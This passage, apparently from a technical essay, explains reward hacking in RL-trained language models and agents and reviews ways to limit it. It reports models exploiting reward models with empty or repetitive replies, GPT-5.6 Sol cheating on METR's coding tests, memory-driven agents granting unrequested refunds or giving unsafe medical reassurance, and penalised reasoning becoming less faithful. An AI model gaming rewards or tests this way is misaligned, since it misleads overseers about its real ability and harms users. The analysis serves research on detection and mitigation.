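Training on summed scores collapsed at update 25, even when the model was also rewarded for correct answers on a tenth of the problems. A model trained on the minimum score instead did as well as one trained on correct answers, and reached the same accuracy on one test set in about 30% as many updates.

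At about update 270, however, the step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on the reward model alone. The language model had learned to give empty or irrelevant replies, such as "Thank you." The reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether anything follows. The 48.3% comes from the best version saved during training, and a designer with no correct answers to test against would have had trouble identifying that version.

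In both failures, the model exploited a learned reward. Cheng and colleagues changed the rule for credit but kept the same reward model, so summing explains why the first failure came so early. The later failure shows that the reward model was also at fault. This reward model was slightly better than earlier ones at finding the first mistake in a solution, scoring 57.5 on a standard benchmark against a previous best of 56.5, so general inaccuracy is not an adequate explanation. Finding mistakes in ordinary solutions does not test how a reward model treats an empty reply. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that a reward model's accuracy may not predict how useful it will be in training.

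The meaning of the labels may also matter. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels for whether a step is correct from labels for how much it contributes to reaching the answer. PRM800K labels correctness, so a step that restates the problem counts as correct even if it contributes nothing.

Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept training with the minimum stable and produced the best results for all three language models. Compared with training on step scores alone, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy by 5 points, but 4.5 of those came from a single test set, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60.0%. The other two models gained 2.0 and 3.0 points.

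A third failure came from the baseline. In one version, the program subtracted the average step score of the other responses from every step's score. If that average is 0.1, a response with two steps loses 0.2 in total and one with six steps loses 0.6, even if their original totals were equal. The model learned to put its whole response into one step, which left the reward model with no individual steps to score. Subtracting a baseline for each token instead avoided this.

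### When a bad response has the right answer

An answer checker can also reward a bad response because its final answer is correct. This time using the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run that also rewarded correct answers. Up to update 360, the checker rejected the model's highly repetitive responses because their answers were wrong. At update 361, some long and highly repetitive responses had the right answer and earned full reward. By update 365, both accuracy and reward had collapsed.

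Here the model exploited an outcome test, since the checker compared only the final answer with the correct one. The reward model could in principle have penalised the repetition, but its training data contained nothing like it. Cheng and colleagues then used a program to detect repetitive responses and gave them a reward of 0. This helped little, because the model learned kinds of repetition that the program missed.

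They conclude that these responses caused the collapse. The timing supports this, but the repetition could also be an early sign of a collapse with another cause. A test in which repetitive responses earned no reward would help settle the question, but their detector was not good enough to run one. It is clearer that the collapse was fast. The program made one update per training step, so a designer who checked accuracy only every 50 updates could have missed the whole collapse.

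### Penalising what the model writes in its reasoning

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that the model is exploiting a test. A designer might therefore penalise reasoning that mentions such a plan, which would be a shaped reward based on the agent's own trajectory. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that strong penalties of this kind made the reasoning a less faithful record of what the model was doing. The model can avoid such a penalty by changing only what it writes, just as an agent can earn Self-Guide's rewards for "positive" labels.

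A less faithful record also makes later hacking harder to find. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says its automated graders do not see the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. This removes the direct incentive to write reasoning that pleases a grader, but it doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning, because methods such as GRPO still make all the tokens of a successful attempt more likely, including those in its reasoning.

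### Cheating on a test of ability

Researchers also use outcome tests to measure what a finished model can do, and a model can exploit these too. In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR reported on its attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole.

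METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the model a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The second figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable, and it must be an extrapolation because it is far longer than any task in the test.

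A moderate amount of cheating can produce a gap this large. If a model solves 40% of the longest tasks honestly and cheats on another 30%, its success rate on those tasks is 40% when cheating counts as failure and 70% when it counts as success. At 40%, its time horizon is shorter than those tasks. At 70%, its success rate stays above 50% throughout the test, so the estimate depends on how the researchers extend the curve to longer tasks.

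Neither count measures how well the model performs without cheating. Counting cheating as success includes tasks the model didn't solve properly, while counting it as failure may exclude some it could have. On the stricter count, Transformer puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI's system card describes instances of the model cheating on tasks. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post.

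These findings show that the model exploited outcome tests, but not where it learned to do so. It could plausibly have learned this from training on similar tests, with a reward for passing by any means. To confirm this, researchers would need to compare versions of the model trained with different rewards.

### Learning from approval without training

An agent can also acquire a shortcut after training. Many agents have a memory that stores notes or past attempts, and a program adds relevant entries to the prompt, as RetroAgent does with its written lessons. These entries change the model's choices without changing its parameters.

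Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe "deployment-time reward hacking" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In their example, a customer-service agent's memory shows that customers gave high ratings after refunds, so the agent starts offering refunds that nobody has asked for. The agent exploits an outcome measure, the customer's rating, but the example involves no shaped or learned reward and no training procedure that responds to the rating.

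Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each containing a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. They gave these to seven leading models of 2025, and a language model and a person judged the responses. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had earned approval in the past but harmed the user or another interested party. Without the history, none of the seven models did this in any case. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest.

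The comparison shows that the memories caused the behaviour, but the researchers wrote the histories to make the shortcut look successful, so the result does not indicate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

Real histories can mislead in the same way, especially when the users with the worst outcomes leave no rating. Suppose an agent reassures 100 people who report chest pain. The pain passes for 97 of them, and they give the agent full marks. The other three become seriously ill and never rate it, so the agent's memory holds 97 perfect ratings and no sign of harm. In one of the medical cases, an agent with a history that favoured reassurance suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

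Shao and colleagues also let an agent build up a memory over 100 simulated conversations with customers, and tested it on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Ten requests are a small test, but the result suggests that a single rewarded mistake can be enough to make such an agent less safe. In training, by contrast, one attempt is usually only a small part of an update.

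They then told the models to treat memories as references, not rules, and to decide independently. This lowered the average rate of harmful choices in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%, so the models still followed the misleading record about half the time.

### Effects on behaviour that nobody rewarded

Optimising one measure can also weaken behaviour that the measure does not cover. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent build up a memory of strategies over three rounds of ordinary software repair tasks, none of which rewarded it for accepting harmful requests. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had the strategies and 54.4% afterwards.

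A similar problem arose when a program searched for the best way to organise an agent's work. The program tried 20 revisions and chose between them by their scores on programming problems. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code fell from an already low 36.3% to 5.6%. The chosen arrangement, which looked harmless, only generated three solutions and combined them, but the combining step favoured more detailed solutions, and for harmful requests these tended to be more dangerous.

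Shao and colleagues tested models that had learned from tasks the models set for themselves. All of them became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. In one case, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

In these three examples, the agents may have earned their scores on the programming tasks legitimately, so fixing the reward for those tasks would not necessarily help. The problem is that the objective did not include refusals. A designer who measures only task performance would see an improvement.

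#### Self-training and misleading memories

*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on coding and mathematics makes models more likely to follow misleading memories. It used two existing systems in which a model sets tasks and learns to solve them. Both systems reward the model for setting tasks of a suitable difficulty, which is a form of shaping, and for giving answers that pass a check, but neither reward concerns customers or patients.

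The benchmark has 41 cases in the same four areas as the earlier study. Each case gives the model three successful and three failed past attempts, along with a new request. The resistance rate is the share of cases in which the model does not take the misleading shortcut.

| Model | Before training | Self-training | With a fixed safety prompt | With a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.7% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
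| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.5% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 73.2% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |

Self-training lowered resistance in five of the six models. Each case is worth about 2.4 points, so the two larger Coder models declined by only two and three cases, while the other three declined by eight to eleven cases. Shi and colleagues say the results are averages over three runs, yet every figure in the table equals a whole number of cases. Either the runs agreed almost perfectly or the figures don't reflect the variation between them.

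The effect also differed by subject. Before training, Qwen3-8B avoided the shortcut in all the finance and medical cases. After training, it did so in 40% of the finance cases and 64% of the medical ones. In sales, it had avoided the shortcut in only one case out of ten before training, so that rate could not fall much.

ANCHOR, the supervisor in the last column, is a separate language model that reviews the tasks, plans, reasoning, answers and check results during training. It describes faults without supplying the correct answers. A program summarises its comments and adds them to the prompt for later training steps. ANCHOR does not change the reward formula, but its comments can change how the model being trained behaves, and therefore which behaviour the existing reward reinforces.

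The supervisor improved on the fixed prompt by only one or two cases in each of the four Qwen2.5 models, but by six cases in Qwen3-4B and twelve in Qwen3-8B, which ended up more resistant than before training. A larger supervisor had mixed results, raising the resistance of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 61.0% to 65.9% but lowering that of Qwen3-8B from 73.2% to 70.7%.

The supervisor's instructions make the improvement harder to interpret. They define reward hacking as compensating users too generously to satisfy past preferences, and give unnecessary free gifts and refunds as examples. The benchmark's customer-service cases test whether a model grants refunds because they earned high ratings before. Although the supervisor reviewed coding and mathematics, the models could still have learned from its comments about the kind of mistake that the benchmark measures. In one training log, it criticised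 a model for "over-compensation" when the actual fault was unclear code. A benchmark built around shortcuts that the instructions don't mention would better indicate whether the models had become more resistant to reward hacking in general.

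## Methods that limit the distortion

ANCHOR's supervisor tried to change a model's behaviour through comments, without changing its reward. Designers can also change the reward by capping the bonus, restricting it to successful attempts or taking it back before an attempt ends, or they can keep advice out of the reward. None of these methods controls everything that happens before training reaches the best policy, so designers also need to test for drift during training.

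### A ceiling on the bonus

Padding an attempt with reflections was worthwhile because the bonuses could add up to more than success was worth. A designer can rule this out by limiting the total bonus for each attempt. Suppose success pays R and failure pays 0, without discounting, and the total bonus always lies between 0 and b. Let p* be the highest success probability any policy can reach, and B* the average bonus of a policy that reaches it. Let p and B be the success probability and average bonus of the best policy for the shaped reward. Then:

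1. Rp + B ≥ Rp* + B*, because no policy has a higher shaped return than the best one.
2. R(p* − p) ≤ B − B* ≤ b, because both average bonuses lie between 0 and b.
3. So p* − p ≤ b/R.

With R = 1 and b = 0.05, the policy that maximises the shaped reward has a success rate at most five percentage points below the best achievable. This is the earlier bound W in a form a designer can enforce. With that ceiling, the sound solution in the reflection example receives a reward of 1.05 and the padded one 0.65.

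The ceiling on the bonus has to apply to the whole attempt, since a limit of 0.05 per step still allows a bonus of 1 over 20 steps. Even a ceiling of 0.05 per attempt can be too high on a hard task. If the best policy succeeds 4% of the time and earns no bonus, a policy that always fails but collects the full 0.05 has a higher shaped return.

The bound applies only to optimal policies. A policy whose shaped return is e below the best can lose as much as (b + e)/R, and the bound does not limit e during training. GRPO's rescaling also removes the effect of the ceiling in groups where every attempt fails.

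### Paying only for correct answers

DIVER, a method for training language models on mathematics, combines a ceiling with a condition. To encourage varied solutions, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, reward a response for differing from the others in its GRPO group. They measure this difference, d, by wording or by formulas. For wording, d is one minus the overlap in word sequences, averaged over the other responses. For formulas, d is the share of the response's formulas that appear in no other response, so a response with ten formulas, four of them unique, has d = 0.4.

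The reward is

- 1 + λ × min(d, 0.65) for a correct response,
- 0 for a wrong one.

Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and reduce it during training. A correct response can therefore earn at most 1.065.

Giving the bonus only for success limits the loss of successes more tightly than capping the bonus alone. Let R be the reward for success, b the largest possible bonus, and p* the highest possible success rate. If the best policy under the shaped reward succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is at most p(R + b). A policy that succeeds with probability p* has an expected reward of at least p*R, so p ≥ p*R/(R + b). With R = 1 and b = 0.065, the best policy under the shaped reward loses at most 6.1% of the achievable successes. If p* is 20%, that is 1.2 percentage points, whereas the cap alone would allow a loss of 6.5 points. A policy that never succeeds gets no reward, so it can't be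 the best one unless success is impossible.

The drawback is that the model still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If every attempt succeeds, the bonus alone determines their ranking. DIVER can help with hard problems only indirectly, by keeping the model's solutions varied enough that one may eventually work.

#### What the experiments support

Hu and colleagues compared several ways of applying the bonus. When they gave it to all responses, or only to wrong ones, test accuracy fell severely and responses grew much longer, because longer responses were more diverse. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Only the version that limited the bonus to correct responses avoided these problems.

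If λ had its usual value of 0.1 in those runs, the bonus could not have exceeded a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. The best policy would still have answered correctly, so the damage must have come from the path training took. GRPO's rescaling is a likely cause, since it would favour the most unusual answer in every group where all the answers were wrong.

In the version that gave the bonus only to correct responses, changing λ made little difference, and even a fairly large value caused only a small loss. This restriction therefore seems to have mattered more than the size of the bonus. Hu and colleagues do not report a run without the cap or without the gradual reduction of λ, so it is unclear whether either helped.

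The table compares DIVER with other methods that encourage exploration, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy is the average over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Accuracy | Diversity of wording | Diversity of formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, adjusted to favour unlikely tokens | 40.7% | 0.805 | 0.575 |
| Entropy-RL, which keeps token choices uncertain | 41.8% | 0.549 | 0.294 |
| Pass@k training, which rewards a set of attempts if any succeeds | 41.5% | 0.441 | 0.200 |
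| DIVER | 43.1% | 0.702 | 0.477 |

DIVER was the most accurate method but not the most diverse, so diversity alone does not explain its lead. The adjusted version of GRPO produced more varied responses but had the lowest accuracy of the four methods. DIVER's lead was larger when each model got 32 attempts per problem. On the 2025 AIME competition problems, it found at least one correct answer 48.9% of the time, compared with 42.2% for the next best methods. That test has only 30 problems, so the gap is two problems.

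#### Whether the optimal policies stay the same

Hu and colleagues claim that their bonus is potential-based and leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. In their proof, they treat d as a potential that changes with each token. The terms telescope but leave a final potential, as in Grześ's example. Here, that potential is the diversity of the finished response. Hu and colleagues miss this because their proof still subtracts λd at the end of the response, as if more reward were to come. Setting the final potential to zero would repair the proof, but it would also reduce the total bonus to zero, because the bare question has a diversity of zero.

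The theorem also concerns an uncapped bonus, given at a constant λ for both right and wrong answers. The reward that Hu and colleagues used has none of these properties.

Half of the claim still holds for that reward, for a simpler reason. A correct response earns at least 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so if the model could write a correct answer to every question, the best policy for the shaped reward always answers correctly. The other half fails because a policy that always writes the same correct solution is optimal for the task reward but not for the shaped one. Its responses have no diversity and earn only 1, while a policy that varies its correct solutions earns more. The bonus therefore selects among the optimal policies, as Hu and colleagues intend. For a model that cannot always find the answer, the bound of 6.1% applies instead.

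### Taking the bonus back

Generalised reward matching, mentioned earlier as a correction for novelty bonuses, removes a bonus's effect on the best policy without limiting its size. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, developed it from a simpler rule. The agent receives every bonus F as usual until the last step, which has no bonus of its own. There the program subtracts all the earlier ones, adjusted for discounting. For an attempt with N steps, numbered from 0, the last step's shaping term is

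−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

The rule works on an existing bonus, including one from a network that is still learning, so the designer doesn't have to invent a potential function.

Suppose there is no discounting and an agent has collected 0.3 in bonuses so far. If it collects another 0.2, it will later lose 0.5, and if it collects nothing more, it will later lose 0.3. Its net loss from this point on is 0.3 either way, so the bonuses cannot affect which action is best.

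This argument requires that a bonus never depend on later actions. If a judge read the whole attempt before scoring its first step, the agent's later actions could change how much reward is later subtracted for that step. Forbes and colleagues note that most novelty bonuses meet this condition. Their main exception is empowerment, a bonus for keeping options open, because calculating it involves future actions.

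The final adjustment can be large. If an agent receives a bonus of 0.1 at each of the first 19 steps, the adjustment at step 20 subtracts 1.9 without discounting, or 6.4 if γ = 0.9. Forbes and colleagues warn that the agent may at first learn that the start of an attempt is good and the end is bad, which is often the opposite of what exploration needs. They therefore propose a version that subtracts the running average bonus at each step, so that the final adjustment is zero on average.

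Generalised reward matching lets the designer choose when to cancel each bonus. Every bonus must be cancelled exactly once, and never before the agent earns it. Cancelling a bonus immediately stops it from having any effect, while cancelling it at the end gives the original rule. The designer can also choose a delay in between, such as ten steps. Forbes and colleagues tested these methods in two small environments, DoorKey and Cliff Walking. The methods kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes made training faster.

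The method relies on the learner not foreseeing that each bonus will later be deducted. Forbes and colleagues say the delay is meant to make it hard for the agent to discover that the bonuses are worth nothing in the long run. An agent that understood this from the start would ignore the bonuses and get no guidance. GRPO with one undiscounted score per attempt also gets no guidance, because the bonuses and deductions cancel. Converting a bonus in this way can therefore help only learners that give credit to individual steps.

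### Keeping advice out of the reward

Harutyunyan and colleagues' 2015 method for arbitrary advice kept the advice in the reward, as a potential that scored actions and changed over time. Behboudian and colleagues later found that the method could change the optimal policy. According to Forbes and colleagues, it keeps the first action of an attempt right for the task, but later actions may be wrong. After the potential's terms cancel, the remainder at each step depends on the action the agent chooses there, so it can change which action ranks highest.

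Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, propose explicit shaping as an alternative. The agent learns two separate sets of estimates. Q(s, a) estimates the value of each action from the task reward alone, while Φ(s, a) estimates its value according to the advice. In the form given by *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agent chooses the action with the highest

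Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a),

and the weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 on a fixed schedule.

In cell B of the corridor, moving right is worth 1 and moving left 0.81. Suppose bad advice adds 0.5 to moving left and nothing to moving right. At first the agent goes left, because 0.81 + 0.5 is more than 1. Once ξ, the weight on the advice, falls below 0.38, the agent goes right.

Unlike LAGEA's bonus, which is part of the reward and gradually fades, the advice never enters the estimates of task value, so withdrawing it leaves those estimates correct.

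Behboudian and colleagues report that explicit shaping succeeds, in theory and in experiments, where the 2015 method fails. The theoretical guarantee applies in the long run, after the advice has lost its influence. Forbes and colleagues object that explicit shaping achieves this by removing the advice from part of training, so designers have to balance its benefits against its harms. According to the 2023 paper, phasing out advice on a fixed schedule can also waste a lot of experience on bad advice and give too little weight to good advice.

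The advice also affects what the agent learns about the task. If it always sends the agent left, the agent never sees the exit, and its estimate for moving right stays at zero. When the advice fades, the agent has to start exploring almost from the beginning. Applying the method to language models would take further work, since the method needs separate action values, which GRPO doesn't learn.

### Checking against an independent measure

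To detect drift, a designer can record the task reward and the bonus separately, along with a measure not used in training. If the shaped return rises while the task reward falls, the bonus is probably drawing the agent away from the task. If both rise while the independent measure falls, the task reward itself may be flawed.

*EvalStop*, a paper on managing many training jobs on shared hardware, turns such a comparison into a stopping rule. The program ends a job when a separate evaluation score falls a set number of times in a row, and keeps the best version so far. The paper tests this in a simulator that mixes healthy runs with runs that hack their reward, so the results depend on how realistically the simulator represents both kinds.

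Random variation alone can trigger a rule like this. If an agent has stopped improving and its scores vary at random, any four consecutive scores have a 1 in 24 chance of being in falling order. Over 50 evaluations, about 83% of such runs would contain at least one such series of three consecutive falls. Stopping one of these runs does little harm, because the agent was no longer improving. A false alarm would do more harm in a run where noise hid slow progress.

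Requiring more consecutive falls before reacting gives fewer false alarms but delays the reaction. With an evaluation every 50 updates, three consecutive falls take at least 100 updates to appear, whereas the mathematics model collapsed into repetition in about five updates. The program could still return to an earlier version of the model, but only if it had saved one before the collapse.

The measure also becomes less independent each time the designer uses it to make a choice. Keeping the highest-scoring of 100 saved versions is a form of best-of-n selection, so the winner's score is likely to overstate its quality, and a final test needs different data.

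### Freezing the rule

When the shaping rule changes during training, the bonus may rise because the agent has improved or because the rule now gives larger bonuses for the same behaviour. Scoring old and new attempts with one frozen copy of the rule distinguishes the two causes.

Suppose an agent's average self-assessed score rises from 0.50 at update 100 to 0.70 at update 200. The designer has the model from update 200 rescore the saved attempts from update 100. If they now average 0.68, 0.18 of the increase came from more generous scoring and only 0.02 from different behaviour. This test would help detect inflated labels in Self-Guide, although the result could also mean that the early scores were too harsh. Having people score a sample of the attempts would show which scores were more accurate.

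Freezing the rule can also show whether revising it helps. The designer makes two copies of an agent partway through training, freezes the rule for one and lets it keep changing for the other. If the copy with the frozen rule does as well on the task, the revisions were unnecessary. The comparison between EvoRS and its fixed scoring system was a test of this kind. Such a test needs several pairs of runs, because two copies can end up with different policies by chance.

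### Supplying wrong signals

Success rates can rise after a bonus is added for reasons other than the information in the bonus. The designer can test for this by shuffling the bonuses among attempts at the same task, which keeps their sizes the same but removes any connection with what the agent did. If shuffled bonuses help as much as real ones, the real ones were not providing useful guidance. In SELAUR's experiments on WebShop, penalising failed attempts helped almost as much as rewarding their uncertainty, which is a reason to run such a test.

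One way to test a program that uses potential-based shaping is to give it a deliberately wrong potential. Reversing the potentials in the corridor should slow learning but leave walking out as the best policy. If the agent still hasn't left after long training, the program isn't necessarily wrong, because the agent may not have found the exit.

A more direct check requires no training. The designer writes out several complete trajectories from the same start and has the program calculate the shaped and unshaped return of each. The shaped return minus the unshaped return should be −Φ(start) every time. If the difference varies, the program may be mixing old and new potentials, using the wrong discount factor or failing to set the final potential to zero. To catch errors in a replay buffer, the designer has to run the check on the rewards the learner receives.

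### Stress tests and false alarms

A designer can also test the evaluator that supplies the reward by changing something in an answer that should not affect its score. Suppose a judge gives an early agent's answers 7.2 out of 10 on average and a later agent's answers 8.5. A program then removes decorative formatting from both sets without changing their content, and the judge scores them again. If the averages are now 7.1 and 7.0, the apparent improvement came from formatting. The test only works if the edit preserves everything that should affect the score, and it cannot reveal a weakness involving a feature that nobody thinks to vary.

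The first version of Shihab, Akter and Sharma's study of reward hacking, from 2025, describes six automatic detectors for agents in games, simulated robots and grid worlds. One raises an alarm when the correlation between proxy and true reward, measured over 50 steps, falls more than 0.5 below its expected level. Another looks for unusual sequences of actions. Since a revision in January 2026, the study has been titled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

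To create a test set, three experts labelled 2,156 attempts. Shihab and colleagues report that the detectors found 81.7% of the hacking in this set, and that 78.4% of the alarms were correct.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common hacking is. If 200 of 1,000 test attempts involved hacking, the detectors would find 163 of them and wrongly flag about 45 of the 800 honest attempts. If only 20 of 1,000 attempts in another training run involved hacking, the same detectors would find 16 of them and wrongly flag about 55 honest attempts, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct.

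The detectors also depend on how the true objective is defined. Shihab and colleagues had five experts propose objectives and revise them until at least 80% agreed. For the simulated robots, the true objective includes energy efficiency, so an agent that runs fast but wastes energy could count as drifting even if its designer cares only about speed. Checking whether a proxy correlates with the true objective is also a weak test for hacking, since Pan and colleagues' agents hacked some proxies that did correlate with it.

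Shihab and colleagues also tested ways to reduce hacking once they had detected it. In controlled experiments, these methods made hacking up to 54.6% less frequent, but performance fell by 9.1%. The researchers expect the trade-off to be harder in practice, where conditions change, false alarms cause problems and agents may adapt to the detectors.

### When the task reward is wrong

All the methods that act on the bonus protect the task reward, even when that reward is flawed. For example, the coding agent can pass its tests by storing the expected answers. A ceiling on the bonus limits how many passes the agent gives up, but passes obtained this way still count as successes. A bonus like DIVER's would even add reward for storing the answers in varied ways. If the program takes the bonuses back, or the advice fades out, the agent still gets the same task reward for this cheat as for a real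 repair.

Comparing the shaped return with the task reward wouldn't reveal the problem either, because both would rise. The designer needs evidence about the program itself, such as its results on tests the agent has never seen or the judgement of someone who reads the code. This evidence only reveals the fault, so the designer still has to correct the task reward.
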